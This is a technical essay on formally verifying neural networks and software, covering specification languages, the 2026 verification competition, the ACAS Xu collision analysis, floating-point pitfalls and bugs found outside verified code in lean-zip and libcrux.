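*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) introduced a broader kind of property for requirements that compare a system's runs with one another. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its runs, so it can express these comparisons.

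Local robustness at a given image compares the output for each nearby image with the network's fixed answer for the original. Each nearby image therefore passes or fails on its own, which makes this a trace property. *Global robustness* is a hyperproperty because it lets both inputs vary, requiring any two inputs within ε of each other to have outputs within some δ of each other.

No useful classifier can be globally robust if δ allows no change of category, because any classifier that uses more than one category has inputs arbitrarily close together on either side of a boundary. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of global robustness that tolerates changes of category near the boundary, where the network's confidence is low. The paper uses "hyper-property" more loosely, for any guarantee that covers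 all inputs and not only those close to the data.

Fairness can mean that two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision, which involves comparing two runs of the network. It can also mean that the network accepts men and women at the same rate. This is a property of a whole population, and whether it holds depends on how common each kind of applicant is.

To check that two networks are equivalent, for example a network and its compressed version, one compares their outputs on the same input. Long-run behaviour, such as a drone never hitting the ground, is a trace property, but each run uses the network many times, and the drone moves between uses.

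### A query in VNN-LIB 1.0

The example network in the previous section has two inputs between −1 and 1, and its output must not be too low. In VNN-LIB 1.0, the language that the competition adopted in its second year, the query looks like this:

```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (<= Y0 0.5))
```

X0 and X1 are the inputs and Y0 is the output. The query describes a counterexample, so if the verifier proves that no values satisfy all three lines, the output is always above 0.5. The network is in a separate file in the ONNX format.

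A VNN-LIB query about an image needs bounds for every colour value. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a network with 792 inputs and ten categories. Local robustness can be defined in one line of mathematics, but the full VNN-LIB version for this network is a couple of thousand lines long.

According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the old language could describe only a single network with one input and one output, each of which could be a long list of numbers. To check monotonicity or equivalence, people had to merge two networks, or two copies of one network, into a larger one. The verifier then couldn't reuse its analysis of one copy for the other, and the merged file was not the one that would run in the product.

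The old language also had no way to refer to values in hidden layers, such as the encoding that one half of a network passes to the other. It had no numeric types either, so users could not specify whether a query referred to floating-point or real numbers. Computers usually run networks with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, whereas many verifiers treat values as exact real numbers.

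VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal grammar. Ladner and colleagues report that each team wrote its own parser, so the tools accepted slightly different languages. Published accounts also differ on what arithmetic the standard supported. Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 couldn't express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 provides the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. Someone who wanted to require an output of at most twice the input could not count on every verifier to accept the query.

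### What version 2.0 adds

Roy and colleagues presented the foundations of version 2.0 in May 2026. A query now starts by declaring its networks. After a line with the version number, a query about monotonicity in the first input could read:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
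(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The "equal-to" line means that f and g are the same network. Two inputs, A and C, satisfy the query if C has the same second value as A and a first value at least as large, but the network's output is higher for A. The example network outputs 2 at (−1, −1) and 1 at (0, −1), so these inputs satisfy the query and the network is not monotone.

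Another declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Both declarations allow a verifier to transfer bounds from one network to the other. Queries can also refer to hidden layers, and every variable has a numeric type. The type "real" in the example explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding, so the result may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

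Every query still tests whether some inputs satisfy all the assertions. An assertion can add, subtract, multiply and compare numbers, and join comparisons with "and" and "or", but it can't contain "for every" or "there exists". A user can therefore state that no pair of inputs behaves in a certain way, by writing a query that looks for such a pair. But a user can't state that every rejected loan applicant could be approved after some small change to the application. A counterexample would be a rejected applicant for whom every small change fails, and an assertion can't express that "every".

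Richer languages exist, but the same restriction applies when they pass problems to today's verifiers. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that translates high-level specifications into queries for several verifiers. Its language has both "for all" and "exists", but the translation doesn't directly support formulas that alternate between them.

VNN-LIB 2.0 also has no sines, exponentials or probabilities. For a control loop, a query can chain ten copies of the controller to cover ten steps, but it can't cover an unlimited number. For that, someone first has to supply an invariant or a barrier certificate, whose conditions a query can then check. Users have proposed extensions, including one for the derivatives of networks.

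| Requirement | What a counterexample consists of | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at a given input | One input | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity, global robustness, same decision for two similar applicants | Two inputs to one network | After merging two copies | Yes |
| Equivalence of two networks | One input to both | After merging them | Yes |
| Equal acceptance rates for two groups | A whole population | No | No |
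| Permanent safety of a control loop | A run of any length | Only the conditions on a given certificate, after merging | Only the conditions on a given certificate |

A property that people can state may still be too hard to prove. Alberti and colleagues used CAISAR to check whether the first outputs of two networks always differ by at most 0.125 when their five inputs lie between 0 and 1. Every verifier they tried ran out of time. They also tested a property of two networks where the output of the first becomes the input of the second. One verifier rejected the property, and two others reached no answer within an hour.

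### What the 2026 competition tests

The competition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total. Sorted by the kind of property, they look like this:

| Kind of property | Benchmarks | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness in a small region around a given image | 8 | 975 |
| Robustness to camera movement, shearing or rewording | 3 | 1,252 |
| Rules or limits for the outputs of one network | 4 | 336 |
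| Several kinds in one benchmark | 3 | 376 |
| Long-run behaviour, reduced to conditions on a certificate | 2 | 92 |
| Artificial problems, mostly for testing verifiers | 3 | 192 |
| No published description, available in both versions | 3 | 195 |
| No published description, available only in version 2.0 | 4 | 200 |
| **Total** | **30** | **3,618** |

The first two rows contain 2,227 problems, or 62 per cent. One benchmark about sentences accounts for 1,080 of them. However, the competition weights each benchmark equally in its scores, and robustness makes up 11 of the 30 benchmarks.

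Two of the mixed benchmarks include monotonicity. One of these covers networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. It fixes one input and considers shifts of 5 to 20 per cent from that point, which avoids comparing two free inputs. As with local robustness, this turns a hyperproperty into a trace property, but the proof covers only the chosen points. None of the published descriptions includes a fairness property.

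The best-known rules for outputs are for ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the software wrote them. One rule is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each rule covers a single piece of advice, and none requires that two aircraft stay apart if the pilots follow the advice. Researchers later found situations in which the aircraft don't stay apart even though the pilots follow it.

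### Changing the system to fit the question

When the specification language can't express part of a property, proposers often move that part into the network. In the benchmark ml4acopf, networks predict how to operate a power grid. A good prediction has to balance the power at every node and stay within the limits on lines, generators and voltages. Checking this requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the proposers added a component to the network that calculates how badly a prediction violates each constraint. The query then only has to bound these violations.

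In LinearizeNN, a network steers an aircraft on a taxiway, and its output must stay close to a simple linear model's. The permitted range depends on the input, but output conditions in the old format couldn't refer to the input. So the proposers added a *skip connection*, which carries the inputs unchanged to the end of the network, and a linear layer that combines them with the output.

Changes like these preserve the property exactly if the added parts are correct. But they can hide a mistake, because an error in the added formulas changes the property without changing the query. They can also make the proof harder.

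Alberti and colleagues compared two ways of stating ten ACAS Xu properties. Engineers state the properties in physical units, such as for an aircraft at least 55,947.691 feet away, but the networks expect rescaled numbers. Usually somebody converts the limits beforehand. CAISAR can instead build the conversion into the network, so the specification keeps the engineers' units. The verifier PyRAT settled six of the ten properties when the limits were converted beforehand, but only two with the conversion built in. With the conversion built in, the Python version of another verifier, Marabou, reported counterexamples to three properties it had proved the usual way.

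Other proposers replaced part of the system with something simpler. In the NN4Sys benchmark, one network replaces the tree of networks in a learned database index. For an object detector, the proposers replaced the main part of the YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns a neural network that controls a simplified drone, together with a Lyapunov function for proving that the drone is stable. The drone's equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, so the proposers replaced them with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the motion. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. These proofs apply to a drone that moves as the small network predicts. Extending them to the original equations would also require a bound on the approximation error, which the published specification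 doesn't include.

The benchmark *cersyve* also combines the control policy, the dynamics and a learned safety certificate into one network. The verifier then looks for a state that violates one of the certificate's two conditions, which are much like those of a barrier certificate. The best verifiers proved six of the 12 certificates valid and found counterexamples to the other six.

### The norm ball as a specification

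Most robustness problems use a *norm ball*, the set of all inputs within ε of a given one. Because each colour value may change independently, the ball contains every pattern of small changes, including any an attacker might compute, so nobody has to guess what the noise will look like.

The ε-ball around an image leaves out many changes that people barely notice. Making an image 5 per cent brighter raises a colour value of 200 by 10 steps, while an ε of 8/255 allows only 8. If the image moves sideways by one pixel, values along a sharp edge between black and white change by 255 steps. A second photograph of the same subject will almost certainly be outside the ball too.

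Researchers use such balls anyway because, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, for most tasks nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network must handle in practice (the *data manifold*). Specifications instead approximate this set with small regions around known examples. A verifier that certifies 6,000 of 10,000 test images has proved the property for the regions around those 6,000. Any claim about how the network will do on other images is a statistical estimate.

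The new images that a deployed network receives have no labels, so running the verifier on them can prove only that all nearby images get the same answer, which may be wrong. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein exploited this in *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020). Their attack changed images by much more than ε, but so smoothly that they still looked natural. The classifier mislabelled the altered images, and they still received strong certificates.

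Such a certificate can be correct, because all the images close to the altered one may get the same wrong answer. The attacked defences are now old, but a better verifier would not solve this problem, because a certificate of local robustness describes only the images near the one the network received, not how that image was produced.

### Other ways to describe a change

Some benchmarks start from a change in the world instead. In MetaRoom, a camera in a room moves or turns. A detailed 3D model of the room gives the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier checks every image within those limits, including some that no camera position would produce. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The best verifiers solved 99 of the 100 problems, 93 of them with a proof.

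A *generative model*, a network that produces images, can describe larger changes. For one benchmark, researchers trained such a model to shear, or slant, images of handwritten digits. The model takes an image and a few numbers that describe the distortion. The verifier treats the model and the classifier as one network and checks all distortions within a given range. Six verifiers solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other eight.

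These proofs cover a kind of change that a norm ball would miss, but only as far as the generative model reproduces it. If the model never generates a certain kind of slanted seven, the proof doesn't cover it. In the cGAN benchmark, the requirement also depends on a learned network. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the requested and estimated distances agree, so the property can still hold if both networks make the same mistake.

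Text needs a different approach because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 2/255. The safeNLP benchmark contains two small classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the researchers generated variants by adding typing errors, changing words, or rephrasing the sentence with the help of a language model. Another network turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all these lists.

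The best verifiers proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples for the other 662. A counterexample is a list of numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A phrasing that the researchers didn't generate may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The verification also doesn't cover the network that turns sentences into numbers.

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the mismatch between meaningful objects and the numbers that represent them. The gap exists even for a yes-or-no question. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", specifications commonly allow every value in between, because listing the separate cases makes verification much slower. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which stands for neither answer.

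### The case for narrow properties

Alberti and colleagues point out that specifying what a network should do with images and text is often impractical or even impossible. Nobody can write a formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian". Local robustness requires only a labelled example and a value of ε, so every team can work on the same well-defined problem. Cordeiro and colleagues credit the competition with an important role in uniting the new research community and developing common standards.

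The tools have also improved. In 2017, Reluplex worked on networks with 300 ReLUs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in a benchmark for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some allow only a single pixel to change. The main techniques, bounding and splitting, also work for other properties, and α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 power-grid problems.

The four benchmarks found only in version 2.0, with 50 problems each, give a first impression of how well verifiers handle richer properties. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these benchmarks, but the benchmark names suggest a cruise controller with non-linear conditions, comparisons between ACAS Xu networks of the same structure, monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, and a network with several kinds of input. The table gives the number of proofs followed by the number of counterexamples,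 and a dash means the tool solved none.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 34 + 16 | 32 + 17 | 32 + 17 | – | 18 + 1 | 23 + 16 |
| Same structure | 46 + 4 | 34 + 4 | 40 + 0 | 28 + 4 | – | – |
| Monotonicity | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 47 | 0 + 50 | – |
| Several kinds of input | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | – | – | – | – |

α,β-CROWN solved all 200 problems, but seven of the 13 tools in the competition solved none. In the last two benchmarks every property turned out to be false, so they don't show whether verifiers can prove monotonicity when it holds. The 46 proofs for networks of the same structure are better evidence that the new kinds of query are within reach, at least for networks with 300 ReLUs.

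On the cruise controller, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples to 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property was both proved and reported to have a counterexample. None of the three tools lost points. Under the competition's rules, a counterexample earns full marks even if its output misses the forbidden region by up to 0.0001, but such a near miss doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. Rounding may therefore explain the disagreement.

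A benchmark enters the competition's main track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and none of these four qualified. All 24 benchmarks in the main track are also available in version 1.0 of the language, so a team could still win that track with a verifier that supports only that version.

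## What has gone wrong outside a valid proof?

In 2022, two researchers checked the ACAS Xu networks as part of a whole system and found that the system can steer an aircraft into a collision. A proof that the networks satisfy the ten properties researchers usually check would still have been correct. Verified software has failed in similar ways, but the fault was usually in unverified code next to the verified part, and less often in the specification or in a tool the proof relied on.

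### Aircraft that follow the advice and still collide

The designers of ACAS Xu first computed a large table of turn advice for unmanned aircraft. A later proposal was to compress the table by a factor of 1,000 with 45 neural networks. Once a second, the system selects a network based on its previous advice (five possibilities) and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). The network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), two angles and both speeds. It then advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary.

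A property of a single piece of advice doesn't cover whether the aircraft can turn in time, or what the system advises a second later. Checking whether the aircraft stay apart requires a model of how they move.

Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft carries out every command exactly and immediately. An encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. It ends in a near mid-air collision (here, a "collision") if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

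The method changes the system slightly by *quantising* the state, which means rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. All states in one grid cell then get the same command, so a program can find that command by running the network once, however large the network is. The search goes backwards from the collisions:

1. Take a small set of collision states and a command that could have led to them, such as a strong left turn.
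2. Calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. At a fixed turn rate, one second of flight is a linear map of positions and velocities, so the program can reverse it exactly.
3. Run the network on each grid cell that this earlier set touches, and keep only the cells where it really gives that command. The choice of network depends on the command before that, so try all five.
4. Repeat the process with whatever remains.

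If nothing remains, no encounter can end in the original set. If the search gets back to a cell where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision.

Bak and Tran first tried to prove safety for every speed in the system's operating range. They placed the intruder at the origin, flying east, and divided all possible collisions by the aircraft's position (4 squares), its speed (11 ranges), the intruder's speed (12 ranges) and the aircraft's heading (240 ranges). With five previous commands and two kinds of vertical motion, this gives 1,267,200 starting sets.

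The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Rounding might have caused the collision, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks and no grid, and the aircraft still collided. When a replay doesn't end in a collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a collision in the original system or a proof that some quantised version is safe.

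In one of the collisions, a fast intruder approaches from beyond the system's range. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

In a more worrying case, the intruder is catching up from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system commands a turn that takes the aircraft back into it. Developers often evaluate such systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system in a large set of simulations. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

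A third collision takes 159 seconds to develop, with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the command switches from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but the network receives two very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. Requiring the same advice at both ends of the range would be a hyperproperty, because it compares two runs of the network, and none of the ten properties is a hyperproperty.

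### Where the system could be proved safe

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the speeds.

| Speed of the aircraft (feet per second) | Speed of the intruder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Collisions with the original networks |
| 950–1,000 | 0–1,200 | Collision with the original networks at 964.1 |
| 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Proof that the quantised system is safe |
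| 200 | 185 | Proof that the quantised system is safe |

The proof for 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It doesn't apply to the original networks, which can give different advice at points inside a grid cell. A manufacturer could avoid this gap by deploying the quantised version, and Bak and Tran suggest that doing so might make certification easier.

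The proofs check the distance between aircraft only once a second, so they could miss aircraft entering the danger zone between checks. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, they move 2,400 feet relative to each other between checks, and the danger zone is only 1,000 feet across. Bak and Tran explain that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

For comparison, they also ran random simulations under the same assumptions, 150 million with the aircraft at the same altitude and 150 million with the vertical separation shrinking. About one in 88,000 of the same-altitude simulations ended in a collision, compared with about seven of the 150 million with shrinking separation.

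Simulation would therefore have shown that the system is unsafe, but it would have been misleading about the speeds at which aircraft can collide. For aircraft at the same altitude, the fastest collision in the simulations was at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882. For aircraft with shrinking separation, the fastest simulated collision was at 343 feet per second, and the backward search found one at 964. Someone who relied on the simulations might have concluded that an aircraft flying at 600 feet per second was safe.

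These networks were an early prototype, and the result doesn't show that the table they compressed has the same flaws. The ten properties also were not presented as ruling out collisions. Proving one of them still rules out a particular kind of bad advice for every input in a region, which no number of simulations can do.

### When the deployed network calculates differently

A proof about exact real numbers leaves out the rounding that a deployed network does after each floating-point operation. The order of additions may also change from one run to the next, because the hardware performs many of them in parallel.

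Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show how much floating-point rounding can matter. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

An attacker can use such a sum as a switch. Let s be the result of the sum, and let a network output f(x) + M(1 − s), where M is a large number. In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the network computes f(x), and a verifier can prove whatever is true of f. On a machine where s comes out as 0, the network adds M to every output. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the order or precision of the additions. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the deployed networks' outputs.

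More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the proof would still be about the exact network. Interval arithmetic with careful rounding helps only in some cases. If the verifier adds the numbers of the first sum in the same order and in single precision, it gets the interval from 0 to 2, which includes the deployed value. If it subtracts first, it gets exactly 1 and misses the switch. The verifier therefore has to determine which orders of addition can occur and which give the extreme results. Szász and colleagues argue that proofs about deployed networks require far more computation. They mention a possible alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors can have a known bound.

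This attack requires someone who can shape the network and knows where it will run. Networks without a hidden switch have a milder form of the problem. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and others, who created misleading inputs just by changing the order of operations. Small rounding errors don't matter if a proof leaves a comfortable margin between the output and the limit, but when the margin is tiny, they can determine whether the deployed network has the property.

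The annual verification competition has to deal with such borderline cases when two tools disagree. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance, which, as Ladner and colleagues explain, changed the problem. Suppose an output must stay above 0.5 and its true minimum is 0.50005. The property holds, and one tool could prove it. With a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit an input with the output 0.50005 as a counterexample, and the rules would have counted both answers as correct.

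Since 2026, the submitted input has had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output falls in the forbidden region with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is valid and overrules any proof. A near miss of up to 0.0001 still earns full points but can't overrule a proof.

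But ONNX Runtime also rounds. If the true minimum is just above 0.5 and rounding brings the output down to 0.5 or below, a correct proof about the exact network would be counted as wrong, and its tool would lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can depend on details of how the network runs. The fixed setup makes the verdict reproducible, but a different setup might change it.

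### A verified compression program

In ordinary software, failures often occur in a part of the program that the proof doesn't cover. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in the proof language Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original.

A program that merely copied its input would also satisfy this theorem, but other proofs cover the compression format itself. More importantly, the theorem applies only to files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker can send a file that no compressor would produce.

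kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of such files in April 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent Claude wouldn't know that the code was verified, and asked it to find flaws. Claude used *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. In about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs outside the proofs.

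The first bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proved any theorems. A ZIP archive lists the compressed size of each file it contains. The program requested that much memory without checking the number against the archive's actual size, so a 156-byte archive that listed a size of several exabytes made it crash.

The second bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but it calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers that start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum becomes 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and may write far more data than fits, overwriting other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct, so a more thorough proof about lean-zip's own code could not have revealed it.

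The result is still impressive, because memory errors have troubled compression libraries for decades. Over 105 million runs produced no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, as one would expect from the language and the proofs, though this doesn't prove there are none. But anyone who used the program to open archives from strangers was also using the unverified part.

### A correct program with a wrong specification

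libcrux is a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, which has verified many of its core modules. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported errors in the specifications and proofs themselves. The two companies were in an open dispute at the time, but the main error is simple enough to check by hand.

A specification of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, contained a rounding error. One step of ML-KEM turns a d-bit number y into 3329·y/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. Rounding a division this way means adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder. The divisor is 2ᵈ, so the specification should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. It added 1664, which is correct for the reverse step, where the divisor is 3329. For d = 4 and y = 0, the specification gives 104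 and the standard gives 0.

The running code used the correct formula, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the error. But the project's settings made the prover accept this part without checking it. The same was true of a second error, a missing step in the specification of encryption. This case is therefore better described as an unfinished proof than as a valid proof of the wrong statement.

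Symbolic Software also found a false lemma that numbers from 0 to 4095 fit into a single bit. The prover had accepted it because the default settings skip the checks for slow modules. The project's documentation listed the module as fully verified, but a comment in the file marked it as "lax".

A later post, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reports that in the proofs for digital signatures, a function meant to multiply x by y is defined to multiply x by itself. The solver relies on unproved statements about the function, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero, rather than on its definition. These statements are false for the function as defined, so Symbolic Software concludes that all proofs built on them are worthless. That may go too far, because the statements it cites are true of ordinary multiplication, which is what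 the processor performs. Proofs that use only those statements can still be right about the real code.

The same post describes two errors that did affect the running code. When checking a signature, the program must reject it if certain numbers are too large. For one version of the standard, the limit is 130,994 and the largest number the format can represent is 131,072. Because of a doubled constant, libcrux used a limit of 262,066, so the check could never reject anything. The signature-checking code was outside the verified modules. Cryspen fixed both errors in March 2026.

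Bhargavan (2026) presents Cryspen's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, published on 12 February, after Symbolic Software's first reports but before the errors in the specifications became public. Bhargavan writes that no bugs had yet been found in the verified code, that libcrux is a young library with both verified and unverified parts, and that the project documents which is which. Bhargavan also writes that every change must pass verification again before it becomes part of the code. But Symbolic Software found no script or automatic check that ever turned on verification for the slow modules.

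Bhargavan's strongest evidence comes from HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. A compiler generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly from the library's 245,000 lines of verified source code, and the library also includes 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, for example on types of computer that the developers had not tested.

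### Where the faults lay

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen flaws in libcrux and a related Cryspen library. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, but the count is consistent with Bhargavan's experience that most bugs occur outside the verified parts.

The flaws in unverified code also did more harm than the four errors in specifications and proofs, none of which made the running code wrong. One flaw caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. According to GitLab Advisory Database's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), an unverified fallback for certain ARM processors produced wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures.

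Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, show a similar pattern. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three verified systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code. The researchers also looked for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

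Such counts probably understate errors in specifications, because a wrong specification has no effect until somebody reads it or tries to complete a proof, while a bug in running code can cause a crash or a wrong result that users notice. The wrong constant in libcrux had been there for about a year and a half. The counts also depend on which projects people chose to examine, and libcrux attracted unusually determined critics.

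The categories also overlap. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) distinguishes invalid proofs, wrong properties and wrong assumptions, then gives an example that fits two of them. People had informally proved a standard search algorithm correct for whole numbers of any size, but on real computers, adding two large numbers can overflow and produce a wrong result. One can call this either a wrong property, because it referred to the wrong kind of number, or a wrong assumption that overflow never happens. The same two descriptions fit when people verify a neural network with exact arithmetic but run it with floating-point numbers.

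The aircraft collisions are a clearer case, because they could happen without the networks violating any of the ten properties. The spoofed robustness certificates had a similar cause, since the certified property didn't require the network to give the right answer. Such omissions may be more common for neural networks than for compression or cryptography. A compression program has to return the original data, and a cryptographic library has to follow a published standard, so there is an exact statement to prove. Most tasks that people give to neural networks have no such statement.

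For conventional software, developers can reduce what a proof has to assume. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof about compiled code does not have to assume that the compiler translated the program correctly.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's code at the level of machine instructions. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the required properties and the behaviour of the processor. People still have to check these lines, because Lean can't detect a mistake in them unless the mistake makes a proof fail.

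## How can one find out what a proof has left out?

People found the aircraft collisions and the flaws in lean-zip and libcrux by looking beyond what the proofs covered. Some of this work can be systematic, but failed searches and omissions need different tests. After a failed search, it helps to know whether the template contains a certificate at all, and after a successful proof, whether the same proof would have gone through for a plainly wrong system.

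### Proving that a template is empty

A timeout doesn't show whether the template contains a certificate, because the tool may have stopped just before trying a candidate that works.

A few test cases can sometimes rule out an infinite family of candidates. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Hu, Breck and colleagues, 2019) does this for program synthesis, where a computer looks for a program that meets a specification and that a given *grammar* can produce. The grammar serves as the template. In the paper's example, the program must return the larger of x and y, but the grammar allows only x, y, 0, 1 and addition. This grammar produces infinitely many expressions, such as x + 1 and x + y + y, so trying them one at a time would never end.

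Four inputs are enough to show that no expression in the grammar, however long, computes the larger of x and y. Every expression equals ax + by + c for some whole numbers a, b and c. The right answer at (0, 0) is 0, so c = 0. The right answer at both (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1, so a = 1 and b = 1. But then the expression gives 2 at (1, 1), where the right answer is 1. The argument needs all four inputs. Without (0, 0), for example, the constant 1 fits the other three.

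Hu and colleagues' tool, NOPE, finds such inputs automatically. It starts with (0, 1) and writes a program that can build any expression in the grammar and evaluate it on that input. A program analyser then tries to prove that the result is always wrong. If the analyser finds an expression that works, such as x + 1, a solver looks for an input where that expression fails, such as (0, 0). NOPE adds this input to its list and tries again. Once the list contains all four inputs, the analyser takes half a second to prove that every expression fails on at least one of them.

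NOPE proved that 59 of 132 benchmark problems have no solution, while existing solvers timed out on them. *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) presented a later tool that proved this for 70 of the 132. The general problem is undecidable, so no tool can settle every case. *Unrealizability Logic* (2022) provides rules for proving that a problem has no solution. Like Hoare's rules for programs, they are relatively complete. A finite set of inputs also can't rule out a template that contains polynomials of every degree, because for any such set, some polynomial gives the required outputs.

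### When "for every" is not enough

A short argument can exclude every formula in a template, even when the template allows formulas of unlimited length. Suppose several servers store data, and at least one of them holds a backup copy. Servers can hand the copy to one another, and the program switches on an alarm if no server has it. The alarm never goes on, because handing the copy over doesn't destroy it. The natural invariant is "the alarm is off and some server has the copy", which requires the quantifier "there exists".

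No invariant that uses only "for every" can prove this. One possible initial state has two servers, A with the copy and B without it. Every invariant holds there. A statement about every server, or every pair of servers, stays true when a server is removed, so the invariant still holds if A is removed and only B is left. But B has no copy, so the next step switches on the alarm. An invariant that holds before a step also holds after it, so this one holds in a state where the alarm is on and cannot prove safety.

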